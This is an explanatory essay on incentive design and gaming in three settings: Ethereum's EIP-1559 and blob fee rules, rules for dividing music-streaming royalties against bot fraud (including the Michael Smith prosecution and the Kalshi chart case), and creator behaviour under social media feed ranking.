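A rule passes the user test if each user has an obvious best bid, which depends only on what the transaction is worth to them and is best as long as other users bid the same way. A first-price auction fails this test. Under EIP-1559, users can state their true value as the maximum and add a tip just large enough to cover the producer's small cost of including the transaction. This works unless demand rises so fast that even a double-size block can't hold everyone willing to pay the base fee. Users then compete through tips, as in a first-price auction. If demand in the example had grown 2.3-fold instead of doubling, this would have happened in five blocks in a row.

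A fee rule passes the producer test if a producer who cares only about the current block earns most by including the intended transactions and no fake ones. A second-price auction fails. Suppose a block has room for three transactions of equal size, the highest bids are 10, 8 and 3, and everyone pays the lowest accepted bid. An honest producer earns 3 × 3 = 9. A producer who replaces the lowest bid with their own fake bid of 8 earns 2 × 8 = 16 from the two real users. Under EIP-1559, a fake transaction costs the producer the base fee, which they can't get back.

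A rule passes the side-deal test if a producer and a group of users can't jointly gain by settling part of the payment privately. The software destroys the base fee so that the rule passes this test.

### Why the base fee has to be destroyed

If the producer received the base fee, it could use private refunds to attract transactions that the fee should keep out. Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei per unit and Cleo's transaction is worth only 60 gwei per unit to her, so she should stay out. If the block has room, the producer could offer to refund her 50 gwei per unit privately if she pays the base fee.

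| Gwei per unit of gas | Producer keeps the base fee | Software destroys the base fee |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo pays the base fee | 100 | 100 |
| Producer receives | 100 | 0 |
| Producer refunds privately | 50 | 50 |
| Cleo's gain | 10 | 10 |
| Producer's gain | 50 | −50 |
| Their joint gain | 60 | −40 |

If the producer keeps the base fee, a refund can leave both Cleo and the producer better off, and the fee no longer keeps anyone out. Producers would fill their blocks with the transactions of whoever privately offered the most, and users would again have to guess one another's bids. If the software destroys the fee, Cleo and the producer together lose 40 gwei, so no refund can make both better off.

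The same reasoning covers any group of users. A group and its producer can share the value of the transactions minus the destroyed fees and the producer's costs. The base fee depends only on earlier blocks, so no agreement about this block can lower it. If users state their true values, a producer following the ordinary rule already picks the transactions that maximise the amount they can share.

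Destroying payments does not work without a base fee, either. If Ethereum had kept the first-price auction and destroyed half of every bid, a user who would have bid 100 gwei could bid zero on-chain and pay the producer 75 privately. The user would save 25, the producer would get 75 instead of 50, and nothing would be destroyed. Destroying only part of the base fee has little effect. A base fee that would settle at 50 gwei with all of it destroyed would settle at about 100 with half destroyed, and producers and users would divide the other half in side deals. Roughgarden found that paying the base fee to the producers of later blocks, instead of destroying it, would pass his tests equally well.

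### Could producers push the base fee down together?

The three tests apply to one block at a time. Over a longer period, producers might gain by publishing empty blocks until the base fee is close to zero, then never exceeding the target so that the fee stays low, and collecting as tips what users are willing to pay. Starting from 100 gwei, 35 empty blocks would bring the fee below 1 gwei in under eight minutes.

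Roughgarden thought such a scheme would be hard to sustain. Any producer could earn more by filling a block to the maximum and taking the extra tips while the others held back. Hiding the scheme behind fake transactions would also be expensive, because producers would have to pay the base fee on them. He was less sure how miners, who were about to lose income, felt about the change. In a survey, six of the nine miners who replied said they would not implement it under any circumstances.

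### Checking the forecasts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared about 70,000 blocks from roughly the two weeks before the switch with as many from the second half of August 2021. They measured how long transactions waited by running computers in Durham (North Carolina), Los Angeles, Montreal and Helsinki that recorded when each pending transaction first appeared. They used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump at the moment of the switch after allowing for the existing trend, the time of day and swings in the price of ether. The old bidding format remained valid and users moved to the new one gradually, so the researchers could also estimate how results changed as more people used it.

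Seven of Roughgarden's ten main conclusions were forecasts, and the other three concerned the design of the rule.

| Forecast | What Liu and colleagues found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average fees will not fall much | Fees barely changed at first, then rose after about two weeks, for unclear reasons | Correct |
| Fees will vary less over time, and some users will wait less | The median wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds, but the base fee still swung between about 30 and 200 gwei | Correct on waits, unclear on fees |
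| Choosing a bid will be easy, except when demand surges | Tips stayed low, and most users set maximums well above what they paid | Correct |
| Producers will have as much short-term reason to follow the rule as before | No direct test | Open |
| Attacks and manipulation of the base fee will be no easier | Rival blocks for the same place in the record became about 3% more common, but the study did not test for collusion | Mostly open |
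| The supply of ether will grow more slowly | It did, and in some blocks the software destroyed more ether than it created | Correct |
| Attackers could overload the network with full blocks, at a high cost | Periods of heavy load were no more frequent | No sign of attacks |

Liu and colleagues also estimated that fees within a block would become more similar as more users adopted the new format. They measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the fees in a block, divided by the median. This measure rose from 0.26 to 0.34 just after the switch, but they estimated that it would fall to 0.10 if everybody used the new format. The 0.10 figure is an extrapolation, since only about 40% to 60% of transactions used the new format even by November. Users of the new format paid a median of 45 gwei, against 54 for the old one, but this may be because early adopters were more skilled.

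The shorter waits are harder to attribute to easier bidding, because the bigger blocks could have caused part of the drop and people who kept the old format also waited less. In data up to late October, the median wait was still 41% shorter than before the switch.

The study also found a shift in miners' income that was not among the forecasts. Producers decide which transactions go into a block and in what order, and they can profit from this. If Ana makes a large purchase on an exchange, she pushes up the price there, and a producer can sell right after her at the higher price. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Liu and colleagues approximated it by the income from Flashbots, the largest service for such trades. Its share of miners' revenue rose from about 3% to 4%, or from about 15% to 30% if the fixed reward for each block is excluded. The share rose because miners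 no longer received most of the fees, while income from MEV hardly changed.

### Producers with a stake in the contents

Roughgarden's tests assume that producers care only about fees and that a transaction is worth the same to its sender anywhere in the block. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023) drops the assumption about producers and lets them put any private value on a block, as a producer who trades on the exchanges would.

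Users then no longer have an obvious bid under EIP-1559. Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei, Ana's transaction is worth 130 to her, and the producer can make 45 by trading right after it. The producer would include her transaction even if she offered only 60, because paying the missing 40 still leaves a profit of 5. Ana would like to underbid, but she doesn't know how much the producer can make from her transaction.

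No other fee rule solves this problem. Suppose a rule charges Ana 5 gwei when she bids honestly. The fee can depend on the block's contents and the bids, but not on the producer's private profit, so she still pays 5 gwei when the producer would earn enough from her transaction to include it whatever she bid. In that case she could bid zero and pay nothing, since no user has to pay more than they bid, so honesty is not always her best choice. Only a zero fee avoids the problem, and if transactions are free, producers have no reason to prefer the ones that users value most.

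Even with producers who care only about fees, a limited block size rules out a perfect solution, as Chung and Shi showed in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021). Their proof requires a bid that is best whatever other users do, which is stricter than the user test of 2020. When demand exceeds the largest possible block, EIP-1559 no longer gives users an obvious bid, but it stays safe against side deals. A variant with fixed tips would keep the obvious bid but lose that safety.

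### Specialised firms build the blocks

Finding profitable trades takes fast computers and private information, so most producers now leave the work to firms called builders. Builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have them used. The person picked by the lottery, called the proposer, normally takes the highest bid. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 92.5% of blocks were made this way as of December 2025.

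One aim of separating proposers from builders was to keep small proposers in business. *Centralization in Block Building and Proposer-Builder Separation* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2024) models producers who build their own blocks and choose how much ether to deposit, with a larger deposit bringing more turns. If one producer earns more per block and ten others earn 90% as much, the best one ends up with about 17% of the deposits and each of the others with about 8%. But if everybody keeps reinvesting what they earn, the best producer's share approaches 100%. When competing builders offer every proposer nearly the same high bid, proposers' earnings become more equal and the tendency towards concentration weakens. This effect depends on strong competition among builders, and it does not hold if a few blocks are worth vastly more than the rest.

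Competition among builders has been weak. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20% of the market, and by September 2024 two firms, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7% between them. Late in 2025 the top builder produced about half of all blocks and the top three more than 90%, as Pahari and Canidio (2025) report in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*

The usual explanation is that some users and trading firms send their transactions to only one builder. Suppose two builders can both include transactions that pay 1 ETH in total. Builder A also has exclusive transactions worth 0.3 ETH, and builder B has exclusive transactions worth 0.1 ETH. B can bid up to 1.1 ETH, so A wins by bidding slightly more and keeps nearly 0.2 ETH. The shared transactions don't affect who wins, because both builders pass their value on to the proposer. Since A wins more often, people who want to get into the next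 block have a reason to send their transactions to A, which increases its advantage.

Pahari and Canidio studied exclusive transactions using data on 15,097 proposed blocks, including losing ones, from eight minutes in December 2024. Of the 5,576 transactions in their data that were recorded on the blockchain, 642 were exclusive, and these paid 77% to 84% of the fees. The sample is short and comes from one of several services that pass blocks to proposers. Over two years of data, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 71% of builders' trading-related revenue to 75 exclusive sources.

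It is less clear whether exclusive access still keeps the leading builders dominant. Zhang and colleagues found that Titan's and Beaverbuild's market shares rose and fell with their exclusive income while they were becoming dominant, but not afterwards. Pahari and Canidio found that only 7% to 8.4% of the value of exclusive transactions came from senders who always used the same builder. Both results suggest that large builders attract valuable transactions because they win often, even without fixed partnerships.

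Some ordinary users lose out. In the eight-minute sample, 12 transactions went first to a single builder that did not win, and later appeared in public. Their senders waited longer, and a trader exploited one of them by buying just before their transaction and selling just after.

### Data space at a price of almost nothing

In March 2024 Ethereum began selling a second kind of space, called blobs. Each blob holds 128 KiB of data, which the network keeps for about 18 days. The buyers are rollups, separate networks that process transactions cheaply and store the data on Ethereum. A rule modelled on EIP-1559 raises the blob fee when rollups use more than the target number of blobs and lowers it when they use fewer.

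The blob fee often fell to its minimum of 1 wei per unit, a billionth of a gwei. In the third quarter of 2024, all rollups together paid 0.000004 ETH in blob fees, about one cent. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (Ghasemlu, 2026) reports that the fee was at this minimum in 24.8% of blocks from March 2024 to early May 2025, and in 48.9% from then until December.

The rule's designers had relied on a lower blob fee to bring in more buyers. But a rollup also pays the ordinary base fee for the transaction that carries its blobs, and this was often far larger. Lowering a blob fee that was already close to zero did not persuade rollups to buy more, so usage stayed below the target and the fee kept falling.

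The same thing happens in reverse when demand returns. *EIP-7918* (Elowsson, Adams and D'Amato, 2025), the proposal that changed the rule, says that the fee can take more than an hour of nearly full blocks to recover. Rising 12.5% per block, the fee takes 176 completely full blocks, or about 35 minutes, to get from 1 wei to 1 gwei. Until it is high enough to matter, rollups have to outbid one another with tips, as in the old first-price auction.

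EIP-7918 took effect on 3 December 2025 and gave the blob fee a floor of one sixteenth of the ordinary base fee per unit. When the blob fee is below that level, the software no longer lowers it after a block with few blobs. The designers had also considered a fixed floor, but *EIP-7918 in Fusaka*, a note by a co-author of the proposal, explains that it could exceed the price of storing the same data in ordinary transactions. Rollups would then switch to those transactions and crowd out other users.

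The fee has not returned to 1 wei since. Ghasemlu estimates that the floor cost at most 2.6 ETH, about $8,000, over 296 days in purchases that rollups didn't make. Rollups' purchases change little with the price even when it is much higher. When Ethereum doubled the blob target in May 2025, the fee fell from about $1.40 per blob to almost zero, and purchases rose by only about 24%. The lower fee may account for only part of that increase, because ether's price rose 22% the day after the change, which probably also increased activity.

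Ghasemlu also disputes that a fee of 1 wei meant the market had failed. Blob transactions that arrived when the fee was that low missed only about one block on average, and hardly ever because their bid was too low. Blocks mostly had space to spare. This evidence doesn't address the designers' concern about sudden surges, and there has been little opportunity to test the floor in one. Ethereum raised the blob target twice more in the following weeks, and from January to September 2026 only 0.3% of blocks reached the maximum.

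## Music streaming: dividing subscription money by plays

A music streaming service pays out most of its income as royalties and counts plays to decide who receives them, so a fake listener can get back many times the subscription fee. On Ethereum, by contrast, a producer who fills a block with fake transactions loses the base fee on each one.

Under the usual rule, called pro-rata or pooled payment, a service such as Spotify pools a month's subscription money, keeps a share, and divides the rest in proportion to plays. An artist with 2% of all plays gets 2% of the payout. Labels, songwriters and publishers receive some of that money, but the examples here treat them and the artist as one recipient.

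### What a fake listener earns

Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $10 a month, 70% of the money goes to artists, and each subscriber plays 500 tracks. The artists share $7,000 for 500,000 plays, or 1.4 cents a play.

Now someone uploads a few 30-second tracks, opens one more paid account and plays them on it round the clock. In a 30-day month the account generates 86,400 plays, about 14.7% of the new total. The extra $10 subscription raises the payout to $7,007, and the uploader receives about $1,032 of it.

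| Fake accounts | Cost | Owner receives | Owner's profit | Left for the real artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $7,000 |
| 1 | $10 | $1,032 | $1,022 | $5,975 |
| 10 | $100 | $4,478 | $4,378 | $2,592 |
| 110 | $1,100 | $7,382 | $6,282 | $388 |
| 200 | $2,000 | $8,164 | $6,164 | $236 |

The owner's profit peaks at about 110 fake accounts, because each new account also lowers the value of the owner's existing plays. The service loses no money, since it keeps $3 from every fake account.

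Under per-subscriber payment, also called user-centric payment, the service instead divides each subscriber's $7 only among the artists that subscriber plays. The fake account then costs its owner $10 and earns back $7, however many tracks it plays. The other artists still get their $7,000.

Real listeners can exploit the pool too. Hao Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, recalls the band Vulfpeck, which released an album of silent tracks called *Sleepify* and asked fans to play it while they slept. (Hao Yu is not the Yu of the ride-hailing models.)

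### Payment rules that resist fraud

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, treat the problem as one of mechanism design. They assume that the service cannot tell real accounts or artists from fake ones, and ask which payment rules make cheating pointless anyway. They define three kinds of resistance:

- A rule is fraud-proof if adding some number of fake accounts never raises the payments to any group of artists by more than those accounts' subscription fees.
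- It is bribery-proof if the same limit holds when somebody changes what existing subscribers play, for instance by paying their fees in return.
- It is Sybil-proof if artists cannot gain by splitting into several names or merging into one.

When the service keeps a cut, a rule can pass either of the first two tests without passing the other. The pooled rule fails both but passes the third. It also passes a stronger form of the third test, which requires a group's pay to depend only on its total plays, regardless of who made them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no other rule that treats all artists alike passes this stronger form. Per-subscriber payment passes all three ordinary tests. A variant that splits each subscriber's money equally among all the artists they play is fraud-proof and bribery-proof, but an artist who releases music under two names can collect two shares.

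Per-subscriber payment resists fraud, but it makes some plays worth more than others. Suppose a service has only two subscribers. Ana plays a pianist 100 times a month and Ben plays a band 900 times. The pooled rule pays 1.4 cents for every play. Per-subscriber payment gives the pianist and the band $7 each, so a play of the pianist earns nine times as much as a play of the band. The band also earns nothing extra for getting Ben to listen more.

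Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rule with a fixed limit on how much pay per play can differ fails both the fraud test and the bribery test. Suppose a rule guarantees that no play earns more than ten times as much as any other. In the example with 1,000 subscribers, the fake account's 86,400 plays must then earn at least as much as 8,640 of the best-paid plays, so their owner gets at least $119. To hold the owner to $10, the rule would have to let some plays earn about 121 times as much as others, and the factor would have to be larger if the bot played more.

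ScaledUserProp is a proposed compromise. The more tracks a subscriber plays, the more of their fee the service pays out, up to the whole fee, and the money goes only to the artists they play. The service therefore takes its cut mainly from light listeners.

| Rule | Ana's pianist, 100 plays | Ben's band, 900 plays | Owner of one fake account among 1,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $1.40 | $12.60 | $1,032 |
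| Per-subscriber | $7.00 | $7.00 | $7 |
| ScaledUserProp | $4.00 | $10.00 | $10 |

ScaledUserProp pays the same as the pooled rule if no subscriber plays much more than the average. When the average is 500 plays and the service pays out 70% of its income, the limit is 714 plays per subscriber. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the rules on the listening histories of 583,000 people, which contain 27 billion plays. Among the fraud-proof rules, ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay per play, unless the service paid out nearly all its income. It cut the highest rates per play quickly but raised the lowest ones only slowly.

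The guarantee also depends on the cheater paying the subscription fee. Someone who hijacks other people's accounts can collect up to a full fee from each at almost no cost. The model leaves out free, ad-funded accounts, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest studying next.

Their further argument against the pooled rule is that the beneficiaries are hard to catch. They define the suspicious profit of a group of artists as the most that any set of accounts could have earned the group, after subtracting those accounts' fees. Finding a small group with a high suspicious profit is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every input. Services can still catch many bots without solving this problem, for example by their internet addresses.

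### Can detection rescue the pool?

Yu defends the pooled rule by adding detection to the model. Each fake account can make only a certain number of plays before the service notices and removes them. At 1.4 cents a play, a $10 account earns back its cost after 714 plays. If the service catches every account that exceeds that number, honesty is a dominant strategy for every artist.

Artists with few listeners are the first to cheat, because a popular artist's fake plays also reduce the value of their own real ones. An artist with a quarter of all plays would need 786 fake plays per account to break even.

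If detection is weaker, fraud grows until a play is worth so little that another fake account would only break even. The table applies this reasoning to the example, with many small cheats.

| Plays a fake account can make unnoticed | Value of a play once more fraud stops paying | Left for the real artists | Largest pooled share in a fraud-free blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 | 1.4 cents | $7,000 | 100% |
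| 1,000 | 1.0 cent | $5,000 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 cents | $2,500 | 14% |
| 86,400 | 0.01 cents | $58 | 0.25% |

Yu proves that fake plays cannot grow without limit and calls this reassuring, but the limit in the last row is 400 fake plays for every real one. Yu also notes that fraud can raise the income of the worst-paid artist, which makes the outcome fairer by one standard. The artists who gain this way are the ones who cheat and have hardly any listeners.

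The last column refers to Yu's proposed remedy, a rule that pays part of the money by the pooled method and the rest per subscriber. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) had already provided a theoretical basis for such mixed rules in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*. A service with moderately good detection could keep a substantial pooled part, but one with poor detection would have to switch almost entirely to per-subscriber payment.

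### What the services changed

Spotify kept the pool and changed which plays count. At the end of 2023, it announced that a track would earn royalties only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the past year. Yu argues that such a threshold may not reduce fraud and can even increase it.

Suppose a fake account can make 1,000 plays without being detected. Eight established artists share 500,000 real plays equally, and ten others have no listeners. In equilibrium, each of the ten runs about 60 fake accounts, makes 60,000 plays and earns a profit of about $11. Requiring at least 1,000 plays for payment does not affect them. If the service raises the minimum to 62,000 plays a month, each of them adds two accounts to qualify. Their profit falls to about $8 each, and the established artists' combined income falls from $5,091 to $5,063. A higher minimum would drive some of them out, but it would also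 exclude honest artists with small audiences.

Yu treats each track as a separate artist and the detection limit as fixed. In practice, a threshold makes it harder to spread fake plays over many tracks, and plays concentrated on fewer tracks may be easier to detect. The model leaves out this possible benefit.

The same package lowered the pay for recordings of rain, whale song and other background noise. Fortune (2023) quotes Spotify's complaint that some uploaders cut such tracks to 30 seconds to collect more royalties from people who leave them on for hours. Suppose one genuine subscriber in the example also plays sea sounds for eight hours every night. The uploader earns about $67 a month if the tracks are three minutes long, but $381 if they are 30 seconds long. Bot detection does not help, because the listener is real. With per-subscriber payment, the uploader would earn less than $7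 a month.

Some services give more weight to certain artists' plays. Deezer, a French service, introduced a scheme in 2023 that does this for artists who reach a minimum number of plays and a minimum number of different listeners. The listener minimum stops someone from qualifying by playing an artist repeatedly from one account, but not someone who uses thousands of accounts.

### The prosecution of Michael Smith

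Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). They played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (WSOC TV, 2026) reports 80.9 million plays in a single month in 2023.

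If all 10,000 accounts were running that month, each made about 8,000 plays, or 270 a day, a tenth as many as the account in the example. Smith collected $8 million for billions of plays, so he earned at most 0.4 cents per play. At that rate, 8,000 plays a month bring in about $32, well above the price of an ordinary subscription. The 80.9 million plays would average about 400 per song across 200,000 songs, so no single song would have stood out.

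Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors originally alleged that he earned over $10 million in royalties (Fortune, 2024). He agreed to return $8 million that he earned between 2017 and 2024.

The fraudster's lawyers said that his scheme had hardly affected any artists. The prosecution disputed this, and the pooled rule supports the prosecution. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) explains that whatever a cheat takes from the pool comes out of everybody else's share. However, the loss is spread over millions of artists, so each loses very little and few would notice.

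Smith's conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the United States. Music Business Worldwide reported that a Danish court had sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 for using bots on 689 tracks. Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years for Smith. An industry group told the court that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. The models above include that risk, if at all, only as part of the cost of an account.

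AI music generators make it cheap to produce enough songs to hide fake plays. In 2023 Spotify removed tracks made with the AI music app Boomy after detecting artificial plays. The fraud-resistant payment rules don't address AI tracks that real people choose to play, a question Ghosh and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Spotify's 1,000-play minimum reduces the income from uploading huge numbers of songs that get a few plays each.

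### Betting on the chart

All these models assume that people fake plays to collect royalties. In June 2026, someone faked plays of a song by a singer who, as far as anyone knows, was not involved.

On Monday 29 June, Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" reached No. 1 on Spotify's daily US chart for the first time, after its plays rose by about 70% in a day. Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet money on future events, had a contract on that month's chart. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* reports about $3 million of trading in it. Two days later, as CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* reported, Spotify removed plays that it didn't believe came from genuine listeners. The removal of more than 500,000 plays dropped the song to No. 4. Spotify paid no royalties on these plays, but Kalshi had already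 paid the winning bettors.

Nobody has established who ran the bots. The accusation against Kalshi bettors comes from Caleb Davies, a trader who had money in the same market. He calculated that the jump had a 1 in 77 octillion chance of happening at random, which is good evidence that something unusual happened but not of who caused it. Spotify has confirmed the artificial plays but has not given a view on the motive, according to CMU, a music business news site. Davies wrote in InGame that Kalshi settled the market within minutes of rejecting his warning. Kalshi said it was investigating.

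If the accusation is true, the motive is easy to understand, because a winning bet could bring in far more than royalties. Fewer than 200 accounts playing 30-second tracks round the clock can make 500,000 plays in a day, at a cost of about $1,740 in subscriptions. At the rate Smith earned, those plays would bring in at most $2,000 in royalties. Now suppose that a contract paying $1 if the song reaches No. 1 costs 4 cents, and someone buys 50,000 of them for $2,000. If the song reaches No. 1, they receive $50,000. Ignoring royalties, the scheme is profitable on average if it works more than about 7.5% of the time. In practice, the purchases would push up the price of the contract, and bots that imitate real listeners would cost more.

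Neither per-subscriber payment nor refusing to pay royalties on fake plays would change this calculation much. A rule that is fraud-proof in Ghosh and colleagues' sense limits only what the service itself pays out. In Yu's model only artists cheat, but the suspects here are bettors, so penalizing the artist would punish the wrong person. To forecast fraud, a streaming service therefore has to include all the money people can make from a high play count, even when it comes from companies the service has no contract with.

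These outside payoffs have grown quickly. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) has a headline that goes further than its evidence, but it reports that people bet $25 billion on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket in June 2026, up from less than $5 billion a year earlier. Bets on music totaled about $500 million on Kalshi over three and a half months.

An obvious fix is for Kalshi to wait for Spotify's checks before paying out. A source at Spotify said the company planned to add checks before publishing its charts. Kalshi had announced on 9 June, weeks before the incident, that it would give risk scores to markets that are open to manipulation, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*.

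Bettors could respond by paying real people to play a song on their own accounts, which would be much harder to detect. A former lawyer at the US securities regulator, quoted in a Benzinga article republished by Webull, distinguishes this from using bots to falsify the data behind a regulated contract. He calls paying real listeners "a gray area".

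## Social media feeds: what creators make when ranking rules change

People who post on Facebook, TikTok or YouTube compete mainly for a place in other people's feeds. A ranking program fills each feed, usually with the posts it predicts will get the most engagement, meaning clicks, comments or viewing time. Creators notice which posts the program ranks highly and make more like them.

### A model of clickbait and quality

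*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game between creators who each make one post. A creator chooses how much effort to put into quality, which viewers like, and into tricks such as sensational headlines, which viewers dislike. Both raise the post's engagement score, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform shows the viewer the post with the highest score, excluding any that would leave the viewer worse off than closing the app. Creators spend this effort whether or not anyone sees the post.

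Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a place worth $100. A unit of quality costs $1, a unit of clickbait costs 10 cents, and each adds one point to the score. The viewer's satisfaction is

20 + quality − clickbait

and the viewer watches only if it is at least zero.

Ana can raise her score most cheaply by adding clickbait until the viewer's satisfaction falls to zero. With no quality, she can use 20 units. Each unit beyond that needs another unit of quality to keep the viewer, and the two together cost $1.10 and add two points. Rewarding engagement can therefore raise investment in both, and higher-quality posts also contain more clickbait.

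As in Overture's auctions, there is no equilibrium in fixed amounts. If Ben always spent $40, Ana would spend slightly more, and Ben would then do better to outspend her or drop out. In equilibrium, each of them picks a budget at random, with every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely. If Ben does this, a budget of s dollars wins with probability s/100, and Ana's expected profit is

100 × s/100 − s = 0

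whatever she spends, so she has no better choice. The table shows the average post that the viewer sees.

| Ranking rule | Cost of a unit of clickbait | Quality | Clickbait | Viewer's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | free | 66.7 | 86.7 | 0 |
| Engagement | $0.10 | 58.8 | 78.8 | 0 |
| Engagement | $0.50 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 0.1 |
| Quality only | any | 66.7 | 0 | 86.7 |
| Random choice | any | 0 | 0 | 20 |

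Quality falls as clickbait becomes harder to make, because creators always put in as much effort as the prize is worth, and effort spent on clickbait doesn't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform could improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since the formula would then be easier to game. But the viewer in the example gains nothing from this, because the extra clickbait cancels out the extra quality. The viewer would even be better off with randomly chosen posts, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is always true in their main example if viewers are all alike and a post made without any effort still has some value to them.

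Ranking by quality would be much better for the viewer, but platforms can't observe quality directly. In the example, ranking by quality also produces less engagement than ranking by engagement, 67 points against 138 when clickbait costs 10 cents. But if viewers differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator can win only a small group and so invests little.

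The model assumes that viewers can judge a post before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This assumption matters a lot because clickbait often works by hiding what is behind the headline. If viewers could judge a post only after consuming it, Ana could add clickbait without adding quality.

To check the link between tricks and quality, the researchers used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by the anger of a tweet's author and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is weak support, and because likes are themselves a form of engagement, the result could just mean that angry tweets get more likes.

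### Broad or specialised content

Creators also choose whom to make posts for. Two models published in June 2022 cover when creators specialise, one focusing on the cost of production and the other on the ranking program.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) assumes that the cost of a post rises with its quality raised to a power β. Suppose half the viewers care only about cooking and half only about football. If one video is to please both groups as much as two separate videos, it costs 2^(β/2) times as much as one of the separate videos. That is 1.4 times when β is 1, which is cheaper than making two videos, and four times when β is 4, which is more expensive. The two options cost the same when β is 2, and above that creators specialise. They then earn a profit because they have fewer direct rivals, whereas competition drives profits to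 zero if everyone makes the same kind of content.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, leave out production costs and look at how much the program experiments by showing posts other than the best match. Each post has a match score with each viewer, and its chance of being the one shown is proportional to

exp(score / τ)

where a larger τ means more experimenting. Suppose four creators serve the same two groups. A pure cooking or football video scores 1 with its fans and 0 with the others, and a mixed video scores 0.71 with everybody. If all four make mixed videos, each gets 25% of the views. If Ana switches to pure football, her share rises to 43% when τ is 0.1 but falls to 22% when τ is 1. Experimenting therefore favours content with broad appeal, because a perfect match earns little extra. A platform that increases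 experimenting to make its feed more varied might get more uniform content from its creators.

Experimenting may also affect how much creators post. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who choose how often to post, and finds that the platform can trade viewers' short-term satisfaction against creators' long-term activity by changing how much it experiments.

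### When rewarding the best match backfires

Most platforms reward the posts that match viewers best, and the total reward grows as matches improve. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how such rules can leave many viewers with nothing they like.

Suppose there are ten creators and 20 viewers. Eleven viewers like football and the other nine each have a different hobby. Every viewer sees one post. If all ten creators make football videos, they get an average of 1.1 viewers each. A creator who switched to one of the hobbies would get one viewer, so nobody switches, and nine viewers see nothing they like. If one creator made football videos and the others each covered a different hobby, all 20 viewers would see something they like.

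In this kind of market, Yao and colleagues prove that every rule that rewards better matches and never lowers the total reward when a match improves leads to the same outcome. If the market is large and each viewer sees K posts, total welfare is at most K/(K + 1) of its possible maximum, or half if each viewer sees one post. But an earlier paper from the same group, *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023), shows that the loss has a small upper limit if viewers get a reasonable number of alternatives and choose among them with some randomness.

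Yao and colleagues propose paying a creator less when close rivals are available. In the simplest version, a creator earns the difference between their own match score and the next best one. Two equally good football creators would both earn nothing, so one of them would do better to switch to a less crowded topic, such as a hobby. The rule resembles the VCG auction, because a creator earns only what viewers would lose if that creator left. It would be hard to explain to a creator whose pay had dropped to zero because another creator made an equally good video. Yao and colleagues tested the rule only with simulated creators.

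### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts from friends, family and groups over posts from businesses and media, to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". Nieman Lab (2018) expected news publishers that relied on Facebook for traffic to suffer. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reviewed internal documents for The Wall Street Journal and reported the points that Facebook used to measure success.

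| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook also adjusted the points according to how the users knew each other. Without that adjustment, a holiday photo with 1,000 likes would earn 1,000 points, and a post with 100 likes and 50 long, furious comments would earn 1,600.

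Facebook made some correct forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg said that people would spend less time on the site, and they did. Publishers lost traffic, as expected. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13%, ABC News's by 12% and Breitbart's by 46% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Facebook had also expected some gaming. A few weeks before the change, Snopes (2017) reported that the company would act against "engagement bait", posts that ask people to like, share or comment.

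But publishers and political parties could provoke comments without asking for them. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about animals struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and that the team attributed the change to the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

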